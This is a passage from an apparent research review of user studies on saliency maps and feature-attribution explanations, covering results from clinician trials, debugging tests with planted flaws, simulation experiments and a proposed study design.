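BagNet's maps gave readers little help in identifying its answer, even though the maps are faithful by design and the model always chooses the category with the most strongly activated map. People picked its answer for only 50.4% of the birds it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it misclassified. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for its leading answers looked too similar.

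If strange maps act as warnings, people should be less confident in a prediction when the highlighting misses the object. Kim and colleagues compared participants' confidence with three measures of how well Grad-CAM maps located the object, and found almost no correlation. This is evidence against the warning idea, but only for laypeople. Someone who knows that two species differ in throat colour could be suspicious of a map that highlights the tail, whereas a layperson would see only that the highlighting is on the bird.

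Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would give up explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding some of the values that models such as ProtoPNet use. This criticism concerns the prototype methods and applies less to the heat-map results.

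### Clinicians and a model that looked at the wrong thing

A fairer test of whether a map can warn experts of a model's errors would show them one they ought to recognise as wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible for patients' acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they read a description that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

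Each clinician began with two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. In six more cases they saw a model's ratings for the three diseases, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to also see a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

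Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had thought these maps were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

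| Change in accuracy from baseline | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models seriously harmed clinicians' diagnoses, and the maps did little to prevent this. When clinicians saw only the ratings, most of the harm was a loss of specificity, meaning they became worse at ruling out diseases the patient did not have.

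Jabbour said the maps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance, but the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps clearly did not undo all the damage, but the data are consistent with them undoing more than half of it.

It is also unclear why the maps failed. Some clinicians may have hardly looked at them. Others may have seen colour on the bones without realising that the model was using bone density as a clue to age, or may have supposed that it had detected something in the bones that they could not see. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, which is close to the view that highlights lack meaning. The trial took place online, and its participants were younger than average and make treatment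 decisions. Other clinicians might understand such maps better.

The trial contradicts the loose idea that readers take any strange map as a warning, but it is weaker evidence against the projection theory. In Yang and colleagues' formula, a map that resembles none of the reader's own drawings doesn't change the reader's prediction, and a clinician would probably not mark the bones to justify any of the three diagnoses. The trial also doesn't strictly test the formula, because the clinicians could already see the model's answer and didn't have to predict it.

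A smaller study suggests that maps may also add little when a medical model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it may have come from another look at the scans, because the surgeons went through the conditions in sequence.

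### Highlighted words that looked relevant

A bad reason can be easier to recognise in highlighted words than in a patch of colour on an X-ray. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people judge a person's occupation from a short biography and a model's recommendation. Some explanations highlighted words evidently connected with gender, while others highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job.

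When the highlighted words pointed to gender, people considered the model less fair and more often overrode recommendations that fitted a gender stereotype. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people tended to go along with such recommendations, including the mistaken ones. The explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones in either case. Overriding a stereotyped recommendation can introduce an error, because some women do work in occupations where most people are women.

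So an odd explanation here warned people about the model's reasons, but not about its answer. A model can reach the right answer by relying on a gendered word, or a wrong answer by relying on words that any reader would have chosen. Readers who treat a sensible highlight as a sign of a correct answer will miss these wrong answers.

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied confirmation in the stricter sense, as a change in what people believe about the world. Laypeople played an investment game, and property professionals estimated the asking prices of German flats. Participants worked without a model, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of how much each feature had contributed.

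The explanations changed how much weight people gave to information and their general ideas of what mattered, which they carried over to related decisions. These changes favoured what people already thought, so misconceptions could survive and even build up. Suppose an estate agent overrates balconies and underrates distance from the centre. A high score for the balcony strengthens the first mistake more than a high score for distance corrects the second. After many flats, the agent may be more confident but no more accurate, even if every score was faithful to the model.

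Professionals who build models can also take explanations as confirmation of what they suspect. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reports a 2022 study by Balayn and others in which AI experts used saliency maps to look for faults. Some stopped searching once a few examples had revealed an apparent problem.

Highlighting can also make a language model's mistakes more convincing. In *HoT: Highlighted Chain of Thought*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to repeat a question with its key facts highlighted, then highlight the same facts where the answer used them. People with limited time judged whether the answers were correct. The highlights helped them recognise correct answers, but made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

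The language model writes these highlights as part of its answer, so they are not attribution scores from a separate procedure that measures what influenced the output. A model can highlight a fact that played no part in its answer, or highlight all the right facts and then reason badly from them. The study is therefore evidence of how highlighting affects a reader's judgement, including how it can make unchecked text look checked, but it does not measure the faithfulness of saliency maps.

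### What happened across 68 image studies

Individual experiments differ in so many ways that their disagreements are hard to interpret. Müller collected 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, published between 2016 and early 2024, and looked for conditions that distinguished successes from failures. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another.

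The most useful distinction was between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding a bias, saliency maps mostly helped when the model was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or diagnosing a disease, they helped only when the model was right. In a 2019 medical imaging study by Sayres and others, for example, maps made physicians more accurate when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

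The pattern is less certain than this summary suggests. Two of the four studies that Müller cites for the benefit on wrong predictions come from the Rutgers group, so they are not fully independent. The evidence that maps help only with correct predictions in image tasks includes studies in which people learned categories from maps, though two of these, one of them by Colin and colleagues, asked people to predict the model's output. Müller also counted outcomes without considering their size, and included studies with small samples or no statistical tests. Only 53% of the studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

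Four studies, however, found that maps did not help people deal with the model's mistakes. Müller suggests that in three of them, the maps for correct and wrong predictions looked almost the same. Readers can only use a map to detect a mistake if it looks different when the model fails.

Even a visible difference between maps may not correct readers' expectations. In a 2022 study by Adebayo and others, people judged whether they would recommend a model for sale. Maps made their judgements more realistic when the model relied on a misleading association in its training data, such as a background. But when the researchers had reset some of the network's weights or trained it on wrong labels, people tended to ignore the maps and rely on the model's predicted labels. People in the related 2020 study also did not fully reject the faulty models. Maps seem to work best as a warning when readers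 can say what the model is doing wrong.

### What might reconcile the results

If people accept an output because its explanation looks sensible, then odd explanations should help them catch errors and sensible ones should mislead them. Several experiments have varied how sensible the explanation looks. The gendered words in Schoeffer and colleagues' study affected overrides as predicted. In Chen and colleagues' income experiment, an explanation that went against people's intuitions made them slightly less likely to accept an answer they expected.

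The evidence is weaker for images. Müller found three studies in which the quality of the maps made little difference to performance. In one, people guessed ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. Another found that well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right. An older study by Ray and others (2019), on questions about pictures, found that maps people rated highly helped and maps they rated poorly did harm. But participants' ratings reflect both how sensible a map looks and how much it happens to reveal.

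The difference between words and images may arise because readers can name a fault more easily when it appears as a word. A highlighted "she" in a biography immediately suggests that the model is using gender, while colour on someone's ribs could mean many things, most of them harmless. This is a guess, since none of these studies presented the same bad reason both as a word and as a patch of an image.

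The effect of an explanation may also depend on whether readers can judge the case unaided. Readers who know the answer can reject a wrong prediction with or without a map, but those who don't may take the map as a reason to agree. In the same income experiment, people who saw generic feature labels agreed with the model more often, which fits this account. The evidence from images is less direct. Yang and colleagues compared familiar with unfamiliar categories, but these also differ in other ways. Müller reports a 2021 study by Nguyen and others in which maps had no overall effect on laypeople classifying dog breeds, but made them worse at classifying images chosen to fool the network.

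Subject knowledge alone did not protect the clinicians from the biased model. They were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy fell well below that with the biased model, whether or not they saw a map. They knew what pneumonia looks like, but they may not have known how a network could use bone density. Judging a model's reasons is a different skill from judging a case, and most experiments measure only how well people judge cases.

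A saliency map that makes a network's answer more believable can help readers predict what the network said but hinder them in judging the case themselves. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the map highlights a pole. Without the map, 30 of 100 readers would answer "flagpole"; with it, 50 would, and the rest would answer "barn" each time. The map then raises accuracy from 30% to 50% if readers are asked what the network said, but lowers it from 70% to 50% if they are asked what the photograph shows.

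This would explain much of Müller's pattern without assuming that readers become more critical in one task and more gullible in the other. It does not explain why maps in the Rutgers studies also made people somewhat worse at predicting the network's correct answers.

The task has had the least direct testing of the three. Only four of the 68 studies in Müller's review included both kinds of task, so the evidence for the pattern comes mostly from comparing experiments that used different pictures, models and people. *HIVE* comes closest to a direct test, because Kim and colleagues asked the same people both questions about the same maps. When the network was wrong about a bird, people identified its answer about twice as often as they found the correct one. However, the study had no comparison group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps changed either rate.

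## What each kind of experiment can and cannot show

Researchers who disagree about saliency maps often rely on different measurements. Those who think the display distorts the scores ask people how important a word looks, while those who study belief projection ask people to predict the model's answers. Those who think correct scores matter most trust tests that involve no readers. A result from one kind of experiment may therefore not settle an argument based on another.

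Experiments with readers are also rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 used phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people. The true share is probably much higher, because the search did not include the phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Nauta and others, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested with users. Many of the 128 papers had weak tests. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and many only asked whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

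### Rating words that have random scores

Schuff and colleagues coloured words at random, which let them separate the effect of colour from the effects of word length and meaning better than any other design could.

Using random maps also prevents the experiment from showing whether a misreading matters, because there is no model behind the maps and researchers cannot ask participants what it would do next. The reading task is also artificial. Participants rated only one word per sentence, because Schuff and colleagues wanted to stop the first rating from influencing the others, but someone who uses a saliency map will normally read the whole sentence.

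### Predicting the model's answers

In forward simulation, an explanation on the screen may give the answer away. LIME's explanations, for example, can include a predicted probability that the reader can copy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid this.

They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted what a neural network would say about film reviews (positive or negative) or about people's incomes (above or below $50,000). Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students came back for a second test with new data and a new explanation. The forward test had four steps:

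1. Study 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's answers.
2. Predict the model's answers for 16 or 32 new examples.
3. Study the first 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the answers for the same new examples again, without explanations.

The model was wrong on half of the examples, so anyone who always predicted the correct label would score 50%.

The other test was counterfactual simulation, in which people predict how the model will respond to a changed input. Students saw an example, its correct label and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer for an edited version. They later did the same task while also seeing an explanation of the model's original answer. The edit changed the model's answer half the time.

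The table shows how many percentage points simulation accuracy rose or fell once students had explanations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
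| Anchors (if-then rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Steps to a different answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of these figures, so most of the explanations could have helped considerably or not at all. The study found two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME's gain on the income data is plausible but needs to be replicated.

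Practice could account for some of the improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute entirely to the explanations. By the second round, students had studied the same examples twice and seen the same questions before, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Comparisons between the methods are safer, because everyone had the same practice.

One counterfactual question shows how little people can learn from a set of scores about the effect of an edit. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," as negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. LIME had given small weights, all below 0.04, to five words, including the three that changed, so nothing suggested that the edit would reverse the prediction. This supports the view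 that marks lack meaning, but no reviewer would write the edited sentence, and Hase and Bansal concede that their edited texts were often unnatural.

Later studies use the term for slightly different tasks. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people change a feature themselves to get a different answer, so they need to know which changes would affect it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps the prediction task but applies it to feature attributions put into words and to language models' explanations of their own reasoning.

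Simulation tests whether an explanation has taught people something they can use, but it doesn't show what caused a failure. Someone who predicts badly may have misjudged a colour or drawn the wrong conclusion from a colour they judged correctly. Success is also ambiguous, since some of the people who predicted well in the experiment by Baer and colleagues described the wrong rule.

### Finding a planted flaw

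People often use saliency maps to look for faults, so some experimenters build a faulty model and test whether readers notice. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. One model was sound, one relied on the background, one had been trained on wrong labels, and one had random weights in its top layer. The team also tested a model on breeds that were not in its training data.

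Depending on the type of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for the sound model, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on the background, and 1 or 2 for the model with wrong labels. The participants' reasons suggest that the maps contributed less to these differences than the ratings alone would imply. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because its answers were wrong, which anyone who knows dogs can see without a map. For the background model, most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the labels in a subject they know nothing about.

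*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included a group without explanations. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The team added a misleading signal, such as a tag or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that the model relied on the signal, they added it to other pictures, and the model's answer changed to that class more than 85% of the time. They warned one group of participants that there might be such a signal, but not the other. The table gives the median recommendations on the same scale from 1 to 5.

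| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The team concluded that no explanation worked without a warning, and that only the concept scores worked with one. That conclusion depends on counting an explanation as working only if people rejected the model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model 3, while those who saw no explanation rated it 4. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject a model based on a few pictures.

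Planted-flaw tests also need models without flaws, because otherwise a reader who suspects every model will seem good at finding flaws. In the computational part of the 2022 study, saliency maps often highlighted the added tag even when the model did not use it. Readers who took every highlighted tag as proof of a flaw would have been wrong about those models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may reveal unknown signals after all, and proposes a score for comparing methods. Such a score can show whether an explanation contains the necessary information, but not whether readers notice it.

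### Explanations that carry no information

People may behave differently merely because they have received an explanation. An experimenter can separate this effect from the effect of the explanation's information by giving one group real explanations, a second group placebo explanations, and a third group none. A placebo explanation, which Eiband and others studied in 2019, looks like a real one but contains no information about the decision. The difference between the placebo group and the group with no explanation shows the effect of receiving something that looks like an explanation, and the difference between the real and placebo groups shows the effect of the information.

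A convincing placebo map is hard to make. If the colours are random, people may notice that they make no sense, or the map may mislead them and make the real map look better by comparison. A map that highlights the main object looks more natural, but it can be accidentally informative because networks often rely on that object. Colin and colleagues came close to a placebo with a control map that highlighted eye-catching areas. It made little difference to simulation accuracy, so the gains from Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves probably came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed about the model.

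### Practice tasks and real decisions

Most of these experiments use proxy tasks, which are simplified versions of the decisions people would make with a real system. Buçinca and others argued in 2020 that both proxy tasks and people's own reports can give wrong predictions of how people perform on real decisions.

One reason to expect this is that predicting a model's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas a doctor reading an X-ray can ignore the heat map and look at the lungs. Another is that the two tasks can reward opposite responses to the same map, as with the barn labelled "flagpole".

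Self-reports are a poor guide too. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The ratings might be slightly informative, but not enough to choose between two displays.

Experiments with real decisions measure the outcome that matters, but they make it harder to find what caused a result. The 2023 trial with clinicians, for example, could not show why the heat maps failed. Such trials also need many skilled participants, and even 457 clinicians were too few for a precise estimate of the maps' benefit.

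### Choices that affect the result

Showing every participant all the displays requires fewer people than using separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores with two displays have a correlation of 0.5, it takes only a quarter as many. This design suits ratings like those of Schuff and colleagues, who excluded anyone who had taken part before so that earlier impressions wouldn't carry over. For simulation, separate groups are better even though they require more people, because someone who has worked out a model's rule from bars will still know it when the colours appear.

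People also learn during a study, whether or not the explanations help them. If participants see the model's answer after each prediction, they may discover its rule from the answers alone, so a comparison group without explanations needs the same feedback. Some students in Hase and Bansal's study struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 examples when they made their predictions, so a low score in such a test may reflect forgetting rather than a poor explanation.

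Online crowdworkers are probably suitable for questions about colour and word length, which require no special knowledge. They are a poor substitute for specialists in testing whether readers notice a medically absurd highlight. Baer and colleagues describe a bird-naming experiment by Morrison and others in which incorrect explanations did the most harm to non-experts. Students are a common compromise, but Suh and colleagues doubt that they can represent the pilots and doctors for whom researchers design many explanations.

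A task can also be so hard that no display could make a visible difference. With two possible answers, someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest will get

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

of them right. If a better display doubles $k$ from 5% to 10%, accuracy rises only from 52.5% to 55%. The comparison of three colour scales by Labarta and colleagues had this problem. A pilot study can prevent it by checking that at least some readers succeed with the best available explanation.

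### A simulated reader

If software could imitate readers, researchers could try out many explanations before recruiting anyone. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithmic agent to do the participants' task and compared its results with human results, including those of Hase and Bansal. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to imitate people's reasoning as well.

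They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers from tables with five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. The explanations were bars. Some showed signed attributions, and others showed "importance", which left out negative scores. The students used four strategies:

- Some focused on a few features that seemed to separate the two answers, and ignored the explanation.
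- Some looked for the features with the longest bars, then recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- Some added up the evidence for each answer.
- A few learned patterns in the bars alone, such as one answer whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol. This ignores the features' actual values.

CoAX has a version of each strategy. Most of them rely on remembered cases, and a remembered case $x'$ influences the prediction for a new case $x$ with the weight

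$$S(x, x') = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(x,x')}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the cases, $\alpha$ is how sensitive the reader is to that distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the reader saw the old case. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The simulated reader forgets the oldest cases entirely and chooses between the answers according to each answer's share of the total weight.

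The team then tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed questions about the instructions. When tested without explanations, people who had practised with either kind of bar generally did better than people who had never seen explanations, although the results varied in detail between data sets. This is good evidence that attributions can teach people something about a model. People's high accuracy with signed bars on the screen is weaker evidence, because they could get the answer by adding up the bars, which Hase and Bansal had prevented.

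CoAX fitted people's answers fairly well. When people saw signed bars, it gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the best of three general-purpose machine-learning models. But CoAX also has more parameters to fit to each person, which the Bayesian information criterion penalises. On this criterion, where lower is better, CoAX scored 25.7 for signed bars, while two of the other models scored 21.3 and 22.3, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best. CoAX scored lowest for importance bars and for no explanation, but only by about one point. Simulated and human accuracy correlated at 0.988, but the team based the simulated readers on the same people's answers, so this doesn't show that CoAX can predict new readers.

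CoAX can't help to choose between displays, because its input is the scores themselves, not a picture of them. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that visual form can bias how people perceive attributions, and that their own design may have encouraged some strategies over others. They suggest adding a stage that models perception. However, they did find that people used more varied strategies, including mistaken ones, when the bars left out negative scores. They suggest that saliency maps that leave out negative scores may be harder to interpret.

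### An experiment that would separate the four views

No single experiment described so far varies all three factors, which are the display, the correctness of the scores, and how well the scores match the reader's expectations. The following sketch is this report's untested proposal.

The experimenters write two simple models that classify restaurant reviews, so they know the correct scores exactly. Each model adds up fixed weights for certain words and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. The "praise model" uses words such as "good" and "disappointing" but ignores "not". The "staff model" uses only words for employees, such as "chef" and "receptionist", which few readers would expect to matter. Both models give some short words large weights and some long words small ones, because coloured text is most likely to mislead people about these words.

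1. Readers mark the words that they would use to judge ten reviews. This is the drawing task from the Rutgers experiments, but here the same people go on to make the predictions.
2. They study 20 reviews with one model's answers and an explanation, drawn either as colours or as bars. The scores are either correct or taken from the other model.
3. They look at several pairs of words and say which has the higher score, which tests whether they can read the display.
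4. They predict the model's answers for 40 new reviews without explanations. In half of these reviews, the model's answer contradicts what the reviewer meant.

Correct scores agree with most readers' own marks for the praise model and disagree with them for the staff model, while wrong scores do the reverse. Each of the four combinations of correctness and agreement appears in two displays, which makes eight groups. Because one model may be easier to learn than the other, two more groups, one for each model, study the model's answers without explanations. Each other group's result is its gain over the no-explanation group for the same model. Two further groups, one for each model, get correct scores with an added sentence: "The model adds up the scores of the marked words and ignores all others."

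The table shows what each view predicts for simulation accuracy.

| Change | Correct scores matter most | Display distorts the scores | Belief projection | Marks lack meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars instead of colours | Little effect | Clear gain | Little effect | Little effect |
| Correct instead of wrong scores, praise model | Large gain | Larger gain with bars than with colours | Little gain, because readers assume the model understands "not good" as they do | Little gain, because readers can't tell how the model treats "not" |
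| Correct instead of wrong scores, staff model | Large gain | Larger gain with bars than with colours | Little gain, because the marks match no reason readers would give | Large gain, because the marked words reveal the rule |
| Added sentence | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Large gain for the praise model |

These are the views in their pure forms, and more than one could be partly right. The marks that readers make in the first step also make it possible to test individual readers, which the Rutgers studies did not include.

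With about 51 people in each of the eight main groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 5 points in simulation accuracy between colours and bars. This assumes that accuracy has a standard deviation of 18 points, which is near the middle of the range that Baer and colleagues observed. A difference between two gains, such as a larger benefit from correct scores with bars than with colours, would have to be about 10 points to have the same chance of being detected. The whole study would need roughly 600 people and would show only how people learn two artificial rules from text. The most informative comparisons would therefore need to be repeated with a trained network and with readers who have a real decision to make.
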